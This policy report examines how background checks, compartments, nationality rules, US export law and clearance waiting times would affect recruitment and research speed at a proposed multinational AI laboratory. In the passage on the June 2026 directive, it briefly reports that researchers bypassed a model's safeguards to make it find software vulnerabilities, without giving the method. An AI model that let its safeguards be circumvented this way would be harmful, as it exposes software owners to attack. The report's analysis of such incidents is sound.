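# How security vetting and secrecy would affect hiring and research speed in an international AI laboratory

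## The security measures proposed for a joint AI laboratory

A joint AI laboratory would be owned and run by several states and would do their most advanced work on artificial intelligence. None exists yet. Proposals for one date back to at least 2019 and mainly aim to share the high cost of computing and ease the race between companies or states. Several recent proposals borrow their security measures from nuclear weapons work. Staff would undergo background checks, work in closed groups and publish little or nothing. These rules would affect who could work at the laboratory, how they spent their working day and whether the laboratory could do good research, though how heavy the burden would be is an open question.

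### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a strict version of the idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Member states would forbid anyone but MAGIC to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, and the paper suggests a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations.

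The site would be closed, with patrols, video surveillance and biometric locks, and its computers would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would work in compartments, isolated from colleagues on other parts of the project. They would have to pass strict background checks and accept "lifestyle monitoring". A footnote gives the example of nuclear facilities, which scrutinize finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. Scientists would also sign non-disclosure agreements, which they could be imprisoned for breaking, and non-compete clauses that would keep them out of similar AI projects after they left. The proposal cites the wartime atomic bomb project, which included Los Alamos, as a precedent for secrecy on this scale.

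Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising and suppressing safety research "could prove to be inefficient and limit innovation", and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. As a fallback, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, which would be harder to secure. They also acknowledge that recruiting worldwide is in tension with security, and suggest that many states could join the ban while few took part in the most sensitive research. They do not estimate the size of any of these drawbacks or discuss whether the monitoring and the non-compete clauses would deter candidates. They expect exclusive resources, reputation and funding to attract the best people.

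MAGIC's task would be to build advanced models as safely as possible, and to stop whenever it could not show that a model was safe. Speed would still matter, because the longer its safety research took, the longer the ban on larger training runs elsewhere would have to hold. The ban uses computation to measure how capable a model is, but better methods achieve more with the same computation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, reports that the computation a language model needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held outside the laboratory for two years, a training run just under the limit would achieve what had previously taken eight times as much computation. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, though they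 accept that it may eventually stop working.

### Two meanings of a "CERN for AI"

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI" but asks for closed-off facilities, an isolated network and clearances. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory at Geneva, works on nearly the opposite principle. Article II of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) provides that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and that its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The same article lists contacts between scientists, exchanges of staff and the spread of information among CERN's purposes. The convention does let member states withhold information if sharing it would harm their own security. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) records a related rule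 at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, in Russia, whose results may serve only peaceful purposes.

The phrase can mean either an open or a closed laboratory in which states share an expensive machine. CERN's ability to attract physicists from many countries is poor evidence that MAGIC could attract computer scientists in the same way, because CERN lets its researchers publish freely and MAGIC would not.

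Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, rejects the comparison with CERN for a related reason. CERN has no significant military use, while advanced AI does, and the risk of espionage is very high. Belfield instead proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies, modelled on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The computing clusters would be on American soil, and American security agencies would do the vetting. Allies would pay a share and have a say, but the United States would probably make the decisions. The partnership would be a looser kind of joint laboratory than MAGIC, with much the same security.

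### Clearances, compartments and limits on publication

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may receive secret information up to a stated level. The government first vets the person by checking their history, finances and contacts. Companies can also vet staff before giving them access to company secrets, but only a government can grant a clearance. Proposals differ in how many people would face the strictest checks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), for example, proposes less strict vetting for a team that builds verification tools outside the core project than for the staff inside it.

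A clearance alone gives little access. The holder also needs a "need-to-know", which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as a finding that someone requires access to specific classified information to carry out an authorised government task. In a laboratory, this means that cleared researchers see only what their own work requires. A compartment applies the same principle to part of a secret project by closing its information to cleared staff who work on other parts. NIST describes compartments as "nonhierarchical", meaning that they cut across the levels of secrecy rather than adding another level.

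Under the telecommunications industry body ATIS's definition of "compartmented mode", every user of a computer system must hold a clearance for the most restricted information in it. For the particular information they will see, users must also have formal approval, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a valid need-to-know. A researcher with the highest clearance who prepares training data could therefore have no right to read the notes of the team that designs the model.

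Other rules restrict the release of research. A publication ban forbids staff to disclose research results outside the organisation, while prepublication review lets them do so once an official or the employer has approved the text. MAGIC would have elements of both. Its staff would face prison for revealing classified information, but other findings could be released after a thorough check. Even researchers in the member states would have to wait for that check.

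### What the security protects

The laboratory would protect two kinds of assets, which place very different demands on staff. The first is model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that encode what it can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's restrictions, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. But weights are large files, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a company can keep them on a few guarded machines and let most researchers use them through an interface that makes copying hard.

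Research methods are the know-how used to produce the weights, including model designs, training recipes and ways of choosing data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights. They are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to be overheard in a telephone call. A thief with enough chips and engineers can use stolen methods to improve every later model it builds, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Locking the server room does little to protect the methods, so the laboratory also has to control the people who know them. Most of the measures that might deter or delay researchers follow from this need.

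RAND grades protection in levels, according to the attacker each level should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The 2024 report defined the levels for model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same scale to research methods. An organisation may choose different levels for its weights and its methods.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of what protecting research methods would ask of staff |
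|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Little beyond ordinary computer security |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Sensitive work shared only within the teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Formal compartments; screening of new hires; software that watches for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for research |
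| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies | Review of publications and social media; travel rules; reporting of relationships; remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work; nobody in more than one top compartment; living quarters on site |

A joint laboratory that expected determined spying by a major power would need the fourth or fifth security level. In 2024 RAND judged the fifth level unachievable at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), still treats it as a goal for 2028 or 2029.

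For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, who disagreed about how much work would be lost at the higher security levels. The most controversial measures were those at levels four and five that seemed likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some experts said that model weights could not be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

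By the 2026 study, the argument had narrowed to whether the protection was worth the expense in a given organisation. Those who wanted strong security mostly did not dispute that it would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense mostly did not dispute the need. The admission from the advocates of security is notable, but it is based on expectation rather than measurement. Only one of the twenty participants had expertise in AI research.

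### How the research proceeds

Machine learning research consists largely of many short experiments. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way to filter the training text, changes the team's shared code, and tests the change on a small model. The researcher then shares the result in a message or a shared document, even if the idea failed, so that colleagues can avoid repeating the test. Someone uses that result to choose the next experiment, which completes one research cycle. Only changes that still work after many cycles go into a full training run, which can occupy a large part of a company's computers for months.

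Compartments restrict the sharing of information that AI research relies on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that new training methods often require broad access within research teams, because other people have to implement and refine them. They consider the rule against working in more than one top compartment particularly hard on AI research, where people often combine ideas from several areas. Their fourth security level would also forbid AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, so a laboratory that wanted to use such assistants would have to host them on its own premises.

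### The claim about hiring and speed

Belfield states the concern most directly, concluding that security at levels four and five is likely to "severely impact recruitment and retention, and the speed of R&D". This is inferred from how much working conditions at secure government facilities differ from those at AI companies today. At many government facilities, employees must be citizens, or even native-born, and must have no close friends or family in a hostile state who could be used to blackmail them. Vetting can extend to finances, drug habits and sexual preferences, and a trip to a conference abroad may need advance approval. Staff often work in cramped, windowless secure rooms, leave their phones outside, and may have to do without everyday tools such as Slack or Zoom. The conclusion is plausible, but Belfield gives no figure and cites no study for it in this passage, and "severely"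 could mean anything from a nuisance to a failed project.

Some people want strict security despite its effects on hiring and research speed, so the size of those effects matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asks in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness for nearly everything on Belfield's list, including secure rooms for all research staff and "rigid information siloing". Aschenbrenner argues that if security slows every American laboratory by 10 per cent, the United States' advantage still grows at nine-tenths of its former speed, whereas the country keeps no advantage if secrets leak at once. Aschenbrenner adds that probably only dozens of people at a laboratory need the working details of any one breakthrough, which would make it feasible to vet and isolate them.

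The reasoning is sound given its assumptions, but it supposes a 10 per cent slowdown rather than estimating one, and compares it with the worst case, "everything instantly stolen". If the measures halved the speed of research, and leaks took a year or two to help a rival, the comparison would be much less clear. Aschenbrenner also expects a far larger slowdown if governments impose the measures suddenly, and the founders of a new joint laboratory might have little time to introduce them gradually.

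Belfield's sentence covers two effects that can occur separately. Security may leave the laboratory with fewer or weaker researchers, because some candidates cannot pass the checks, some never apply and some researchers resign. It may also slow those who do work there, by lengthening each research cycle or by leading them to repeat what another compartment has already tried. If both occur, the effects multiply. For illustration, if a laboratory fills 80 per cent of its research posts and each researcher completes 90 per cent of the cycles that an unrestricted colleague would, it runs 72 per cent of the experiments it planned. The real loss could be greater if the missing researchers included the people with the best ideas, or smaller if the laboratory had too few chips to keep a full staff busy.

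How many candidates the vetting would deter also depends on their other options. MAGIC's limit of 10^24 operations is a twentieth of the computation that Belfield gives for GPT-4, a model from 2023, so a researcher who disliked the vetting could not do the same work at a company and would have to choose smaller models or another field. Belfield's partnership would begin with a pilot project and absorb the remaining private projects only in a later phase. Until then, a candidate could refuse the clearance and keep working on frontier AI at a private company. Today's weapons laboratories also compete with private employers, so their hiring record is a closer guide to Belfield's partnership than to MAGIC.

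## Nationality rules and the pool of AI researchers

Vetting examines a candidate's own history, so a clean record helps. A nationality rule is cruder. The laboratory lists the countries whose nationals it will accept, and its personnel office rejects everyone else before an investigator opens a file. If the list includes Canada but not China, a Chinese citizen cannot apply, even if a Canadian with the same training, equally sound finances and the same ten years in California can. A clean record makes no difference, and the laboratory never finds out whether the person it turned away was a risk.

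A joint laboratory could become subject to a nationality rule in two ways. The founding states could reserve its posts for their own nationals, so the choice of member states would also determine who could be hired. Or the host state could apply its own law to the foreign staff, as the United States did at an American company in June 2026.

### Where leading AI researchers come from

Most published figures rest on one method. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank at the Paulson Institute, recorded where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, took their first degrees and where they worked. Because the conference rejects about three-quarters of submissions, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) uses "top-tier" to mean all NeurIPS authors, whom it treats as roughly the best fifth of the field.

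By this count, 29 per cent of top-tier researchers in 2019 had a first degree from a Chinese university, and 47 per cent did in 2022. The American share was 20 per cent in 2019 and about 18 per cent in 2022, according to The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.: Talent*. In March 2026 The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. Half of these authors had begun their studies in China and 12 per cent in the United States.

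The often-quoted 38 per cent refers to a narrower group, the top-tier researchers who worked at American institutions in 2022. In that group, 38 per cent had Chinese first degrees and 37 per cent had American ones, according to MacroPolo data reported in The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. The Economist puts both shares at about 35 per cent for 2025.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) uses the same number, 38 per cent, for China's share of all researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences, and adds that 72 per cent of China-educated researchers work in the United States. Both figures match an unsigned "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, on a website that uses MacroPolo's name. That version puts the share of China-educated researchers who stayed in China in 2019 at only 16 per cent. In the original data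 it is 37 per cent, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and Sheehan worked on the original study. The Economist's figure for 2025 is 68 per cent. The numbers for 2024 are too doubtful to use.

A study of senior researchers gives a lower Chinese share. In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, combined three lists of 100 US-based AI researchers: the most published, the most cited, and those with the highest h-index, a measure that reflects both. Removing duplicates left 217 people. About 70 per cent were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China (23 per cent of the 217), 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan. But most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, so the list is a poor guide to the younger people who train models today.

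None of these studies recorded citizenship. Country of first degree is only a proxy for it, and errs in both directions. A graduate of Peking University who moved to Stanford and became an American citizen counts as Chinese, while an Indian national with a first degree from MIT counts as American. The first error is probably larger in the United States, because so many people settle there. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Some must have become citizens by now, though the study does not count them. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) does use citizenship, and found that non-citizens made up nearly half of those earning AI-relevant doctorates at American universities.

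Conference papers may also overstate China's share of the people a frontier laboratory would want. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need such papers for promotion, whereas many of the best American researchers work at secretive companies. Of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, although that list included marketing and design staff. At Meta's "superintelligence lab", half the researchers came from China, according to a leaked list. These shares differ too much for either company to represent the industry.

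### How much of the pool each rule would leave

The table shows the share of NeurIPS authors who could still apply to a joint laboratory that recruits from that pool, with country of first degree used as a proxy for nationality. Europe's share for 2025 is an estimate. In 2019, 51% of all authors came from outside the United States and China, and 17% of all authors came from Europe. The estimate is based on the assumption that Europe still supplies a third of the authors from outside those two countries.

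| Whom the laboratory may hire | Share of the 2019 pool | Share of the 2025 pool |
|---|---|---|
| US nationals only | 20% | 12% |
| US and European nationals | 37% | about 25% |
| Nationals of every country except China | 71% | about 50% |
| US, European and Chinese nationals | 66% | about 75% |

Other allies would add a little to the second row. South Korea, for example, supplied 2 per cent of the pool in 2022. No alliance without China can include more than 50 per cent of the pool. If China joined the United States and Europe, the eligible pool would triple.

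These shares exaggerate what a Western laboratory would lose in practice, because most of the people it excluded would not have applied. In 2025, 68 per cent of the authors with Chinese first degrees were still in China. Those who had left made up about 16 per cent of all authors, or about a quarter of the some 63 per cent who worked outside Chinese organisations. A ban on Chinese nationals would exclude fewer than this, since some of those who left have changed nationality. An American laboratory that hired only people already at American institutions would lose up to 35 per cent of its candidates.

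Even the strictest rule would leave enough people to fill the posts. The 2025 conference accepted roughly 5,000 papers with six or seven authors each, and 12 per cent of those authors is probably a few thousand people. But the rule would lower the quality of hires. If ability is spread evenly across countries, a laboratory that admitted only US nationals could hire about 12 of the world's best 100 researchers and would have to fill its other posts with less able people. For a project that depends on a few unusually good ideas, that could be a greater loss than leaving some posts unfilled.

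Chinese membership would also change the purpose of the rule. As a part-owner of the laboratory, China would have a right to much of what its spies would otherwise try to steal. Members would still have reason to keep some work from one another, but they could no longer treat every Chinese applicant as a possible agent of an outside rival.

### How US law treats a conversation as an export

American law can keep foreign researchers from their work even if their employer has no nationality rule. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology with military uses. When an employer releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. For example, showing a controlled design to a Chinese national in San Francisco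 counts as an export to China. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

The employer must first determine whether the rules control the information and whether they require a licence for the employee's country. Some exceptions allow the release of certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence. Just Security explains that no comparable exception covers nationals of China. The employer must apply to the Commerce Department separately for each of them. Officials read the person's CV and judge the risk of diversion, which is the passing of information to someone with no right to it. They can attach conditions to an approval, such as a technology control plan that sets out who may see what. While they decide, the employer must keep the person away from the controlled work.

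Military technology falls under stricter rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The US government has a policy of denying applications for Chinese nationals under these rules, so an application has almost no chance of approval. AI makes the rules harder to follow because a model can produce controlled information on demand. A researcher who tests whether a model could help build a weapon may receive such information, and the laboratory cannot always know this beforehand. Just Security expects companies to keep some staff out of these tests, but not away from models in general.

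Even the arms rules sometimes allow criteria other than nationality. One section permits certain transfers if the organisation relies on a clearance from the host government or screens its employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, which include regular travel there, business ties and continuing contact with government agents. Unlike a nationality ban, such a check can distinguish between people of the same nationality.

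A joint laboratory on American soil would face these rules whenever an American showed controlled work to a foreign colleague. A site abroad would still be partly subject to them, because the law also covers "deemed re-exports", the release of American technology in one foreign country to a national of another. The founders would need a broad exemption before work began. Otherwise, a researcher hired from a member state might have to wait for an American licence before reading the team's code. If China were a member, the United States would also have to reverse its policy of denying licences for China for any work that the arms rules covered.

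### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

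The letter required a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer either model. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the requirement covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it, and Anthropic would also have to apply for individually validated licences. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and threatened criminal and civil penalties. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, an export control expert said the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use such models remotely and export regulations do not control remote access.

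Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). An employer could apply such a rule to its staff much more easily, since it already holds their immigration papers.

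Officials' stated reasons for the order concerned customers. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported a further concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. Neither concern involved an accusation against Anthropic's researchers, but the order also covered them because export law treats foreign colleagues much like foreign customers.

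The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it approved more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 and dropped the licence requirement for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's. The controls on Fable 5 stayed (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms. By then Anthropic had promised to work with the government on future releases and had trained a new filter against the technique Amazon had found. On 30 June a second letter ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. The order had barred Anthropic's foreign staff from Mythos 5 for 14 days and from Fable 5 for 18.

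Officials had earlier discussed a much broader ban, which would have barred foreign employees at all American AI laboratories from frontier models, the most advanced ones, according to a report in The Information that Just Security summarises. Industry objections kept the ban out of an executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that, in the days before the letter, companies were still working to ensure that foreign researchers could continue to develop the most advanced models. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully for hiring the best people from anywhere in the world, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that developing frontier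 models might become illegal if the government applied the Anthropic order to every company, because so many foreigners work on them.

The June settlement covered only the two models, and the threat to other models remained. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was still presenting export controls as a way to rein in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

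No one appears to have published an estimate of how much research Anthropic lost. The company's account of 30 June covers safeguards and its relations with the government, but does not mention any delay to its own projects. NDTV, summarising reporting by The New York Times, describes confusion among the staff, who heard several explanations from managers and asked one another what to believe. The episode would be a weak test of the effect on research speed because it was short, Anthropic's older models stayed available, and foreign staff kept their jobs.

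The episode is better evidence of how suddenly a host state can act. Anthropic's executives had less than 90 minutes to withdraw the models, and the order made no exception for allies. In *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it stopped friendly governments from using the models for cyber defence. Belfield's partnership would run the same risk because its computers would be on American soil. British or Japanese researchers there could lose access to their own project within hours unless its founding agreement ruled this out.

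### Espionage, loyalty and rival employers

The security argument for a nationality rule begins with how strong the attackers are. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes spy agencies that could spend years recruiting agents at every level of a project while hackers attacked its computers, and that have more than 1,000 people for such operations. The article also warns that a government might be unable to complete background checks on a large fraction of the people it wanted, because so many come from China. An American investigator cannot easily interview an applicant's former neighbours in Chengdu, and the records there belong to the state under suspicion. That state can also threaten relatives who still live there. A nationality rule avoids these difficulties and takes only minutes to apply.

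A nationality rule can reduce the risk of employing a spy considerably even if almost everyone it excludes is loyal. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers, 100 of them nationals of a hostile state. If each of those 100 has a one in 200 chance of working for that state's intelligence service, and everyone else has a one in 2,000 chance, the laboratory has about an even chance of employing at least one spy. Replacing the 100 with people from other countries lowers that chance to about 22 per cent. The rates are invented, but the example shows why a security officer might favour a rule that is unfair to nearly everyone it affects.

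In the same example, the laboratory turns away 100 people, of whom 99 or 100 are loyal. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on the real rates, which are not public, and on how the attacker responds. Spies can work for a state other than their own, so an intelligence agency that knows the rule can concentrate on recruiting citizens of member states who are in debt or hold a grudge. The rule would then protect the laboratory less.

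Critics add that excluded researchers may go to work for a rival. ITIF (2025), an American technology policy institute, describes the contest for researchers as largely zero-sum because each Chinese-born researcher the United States attracts is one fewer for China. After the June directive, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Even a few departures can matter. Only ten of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang traced had moved to Chinese institutions, but one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now build on. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, KrASIA reported.

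The record does not support predictions that suspicion alone would cause a mass departure. The 87 who stayed did so through years of visa delays, prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists and searches at the border, but they could still hold the jobs they had come for. A rule barring them from those jobs would be a stronger push to leave than anything in that period, so we can infer little about how they would respond from the fact that they stayed.

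Researchers earlier in their careers seem easier to lose. The share of Chinese graduates in the NeurIPS data who stayed in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68 per cent in 2025. The Economist attributes this partly to visa uncertainty and suspicion in America, and partly to better universities, grants and salaries in China. A nationality rule would therefore add to a trend that has other causes.

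ITIF's one-for-one count probably overstates what a rival would gain. An excluded researcher can stay in the country, and 40 of the 87 who stayed are professors at American universities. Chinese companies also do not depend on people returning from abroad. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised American companies in January 2025, held a foreign degree.

Because MAGIC would ban outside training runs, the effect of rejecting Chinese researchers would depend on whether China joined the agreement. If China stayed out, a rejected researcher could continue frontier work only by moving to a country outside the agreement, such as China. If China joined, it would have no lawful rival lab for them to move to, and the argument about lost talent would be much weaker.

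A laboratory could limit the loss by applying the rule to fewer posts. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, told AI Frontiers that the strictest protections would affect only small groups working directly on the frontier models. A nationality rule for those groups alone would exclude far fewer people, but it would protect research methods less, because many more staff know them.

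## Clearance by several governments and the wait for a decision

A researcher whose nationality the laboratory accepts still needs a clearance before seeing secret work. Getting one usually takes months when one government is in charge, but it could take years when several are, depending on whether they share one investigation or each conduct their own.

### One applicant's route through the process

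The United States publishes more about its procedure than most countries do. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, an applicant to an intelligence agency needs a conditional job offer before filling in Standard Form 86, which asks about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Some agencies require a polygraph test, in which an examiner records the applicant's breathing, pulse and sweating while asking about crime, drugs, espionage and lies on the form. Some also ask for a psychological or medical examination.

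Investigators check credit and government records and confirm where the applicant has lived, worked and studied. They interview the applicant, friends, neighbours, supervisors and colleagues. Adjudicators then weigh the findings against 13 criteria, which include finances, criminal conduct and foreign influence. A bad finding does not necessarily end the application. Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers, explains that adjudicators consider how serious and recent the problem was and whether it is likely to recur. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

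According to the intelligence agencies, the whole process takes nine to twelve months on average. Other official figures for 2026 are much lower, mainly because they measure something else.

### What the American figures measure

All the figures in the table are for Top Secret clearances or for the "High Risk" category that includes them.

| Days | Part of the process | Cases included |
|---|---|---|
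| 24 | Preliminary decision that lets a person start work, April to June 2026 | Agencies that report it |
| 57 | Investigation only, at the end of March 2026 | Fastest 90% |
| 67 | Investigation only, April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% |
| 82 | Investigation only, April to June 2026 | All |
| 146 | Whole process across government, projected for April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% |
| 243 | Whole process for employees of defence contractors, 2026 | All |

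The 57-day figure comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March, the second quarter of the American fiscal year. The council oversees vetting reform. The figure covers investigations by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does about 95 per cent of the government's background checks. It excludes the time spent on the form and adjudication, as well as the slowest tenth of cases, and reflects DCSA's speed "by the end of the quarter". The council's next report, the newest available, gives 90 days for the same quarter without explaining the change. The higher figure is probably an average over all three months.

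The newest report is the first to include every case. Investigations from April to June took 82 days on average, or 67 without the slowest tenth, so the slowest tenth averaged about 220 days. Applicants who have lived in several countries are more likely than most to be in that group.

The council measures the whole process from when an agency begins to collect information from the applicant to when the decision enters a government database. It projects 146 days for April to June, about twice its target of 75. The 243-day figure is DCSA's for industry applicants (employees of government contractors), as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site. It consists of 20 days for initiation (the form and its review), 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. The 243 days include the slowest cases, which explains part of the gap between the two figures. Adjudication probably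 accounts for much of the rest, since it took only 40 days across the government in the summer of 2025, according to Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*. An earlier industry figure of 227 days, in ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026), omitted the slowest tenth of cases, so the rise to 243 does not prove that applicants now wait longer.

Because a joint laboratory would not be an American agency, its American staff might have to join the contractors' queue. If it recruited 100 researchers a year and each waited 243 days, about 67 would be waiting at any time. If each waited 146 days, 40 would be waiting. This assumes nobody takes another job while waiting, although the council says many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of vetting.

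The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of American recruits can start work after a preliminary decision, without waiting for the final one, though only about half of agencies supplied data. A joint laboratory could make less use of early starts. Contractors' staff need a temporary clearance to see secrets early, and Jones notes that non-citizens cannot get one under American rules. An American's temporary clearance does not cover NATO's secrets unless the holder also has a final decision at the lower Secret level. Foreign recruits could begin with unclassified work, but a laboratory under the strictest rules might have little of it.

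### The audit of the official times

*Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, found that official American data from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. Auditors examined 42 statistics on timing from seven agencies and found 36 inaccurate, a third by 20 per cent or more. They chose the agencies deliberately, so these proportions do not describe the whole government. But most of the errors came from one mistake by DCSA, which affected the timing data for 95 per cent of all clearances completed.

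The rules required DCSA to remove the tenth of cases with the longest total times and then average each stage over the remaining cases. DCSA removed those cases but also removed the slowest tenth at each stage, so the stage averages came out too low. Suppose an applicant passes through the investigation quickly and then waits 200 days for adjudication, with a total just short enough to stay in the sample. DCSA's method left those 200 days out of the adjudication average, although the rules required including them. One agency's average for initiation appeared as 28 days and should have been 36. The Defense Department also received credit for meeting a target for contractors that it had missed.

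The official processing times also left out the time applicants spent on the form, typically 3 to 10 days, and any time they needed to correct it, for a total of up to 15 days. DCSA corrected its calculation for data from fiscal 2025 onward, so the 2026 figures do not contain the main error. GAO still found that the office in charge had no proper process for checking the data agencies send it.

### British and Australian waits

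Britain publishes targets for vetting times but not the actual times. Its vetting office, UKSV, aims to finish 85 per cent of cases for Developed Vetting, the level for the most sensitive posts, within 95 days. It finished 7 per cent of cases within that time in April 2022 and 54 per cent in November 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). The minister responsible later told Parliament that the office had recovered and now met all its targets (Jarvis, 2025, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*). When asked for average times in the same month, he did not provide them (Jarvis, 2025, *Vetting*).

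The British target also excludes the time taken to make the final decision. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, makes its own assessment after receiving the results of UKSV's investigation. The regulator's *Developed Vetting (DV) clearance applications* (2024) reports that this assessment took 12 days on average between 2013 and 2024, but 38 days in the last year of that period.

Australia is more open about waiting times. On 26 November 2026, the government's vetting agency reported that Positive Vetting, the highest level it lists, had taken a median of 184 working days, or more than eight months, over the previous twelve months (AGSVA, 2026). Priority cases took 84 working days, about four months. A government could get its researchers into the laboratory sooner by giving their cases priority, but other applicants would then wait longer.

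### How often governments refuse

No current refusal rate exists for the United States. Jones found that the last table to name individual agencies, for fiscal 2015, put refusals at 8.5 per cent for the CIA, 6.1 per cent for the National Security Agency and 0.1 per cent for the FBI. These rates are not directly comparable, because the FBI could drop an applicant at an earlier check of general suitability without recording a refusal. For the Defense Department, the nearest figure is 1,810 refusals and withdrawals among 836,461 decisions in fiscal 2021, or 0.2 per cent, but many of those decisions did not concern new clearances.

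Britain has published even less about refusals. When a member of the public asked the Cabinet Office for its refusal figures, it withheld them. It then told the Information Commissioner's Office that it did not hold some of them, because departments do not always report the outcome to the vetting office. Between 2013 and 2024, the nuclear regulator told 25 people that it intended to refuse them clearance, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people applied.

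Money problems were the most common reason for refusing clearance in the one American breakdown that Jones could find. Of 486 contractors refused in 2017, 378 had financial problems on their record, and only 33 were refused partly over foreign influence. Nearly all the applicants were presumably American citizens. Foreign ties would be normal among the staff of an international laboratory, so their refusal rate would probably be higher than national rates.

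### A candidate who has lived in five countries

Among allies, a person's country of citizenship usually carries out the investigation. Canada would therefore investigate a Canadian citizen who has a first degree from India and a doctorate from Toronto and has since worked in Britain, Singapore and Beijing. NATO follows this practice and asks each international staff member's government for a clearance instead of vetting the person itself.

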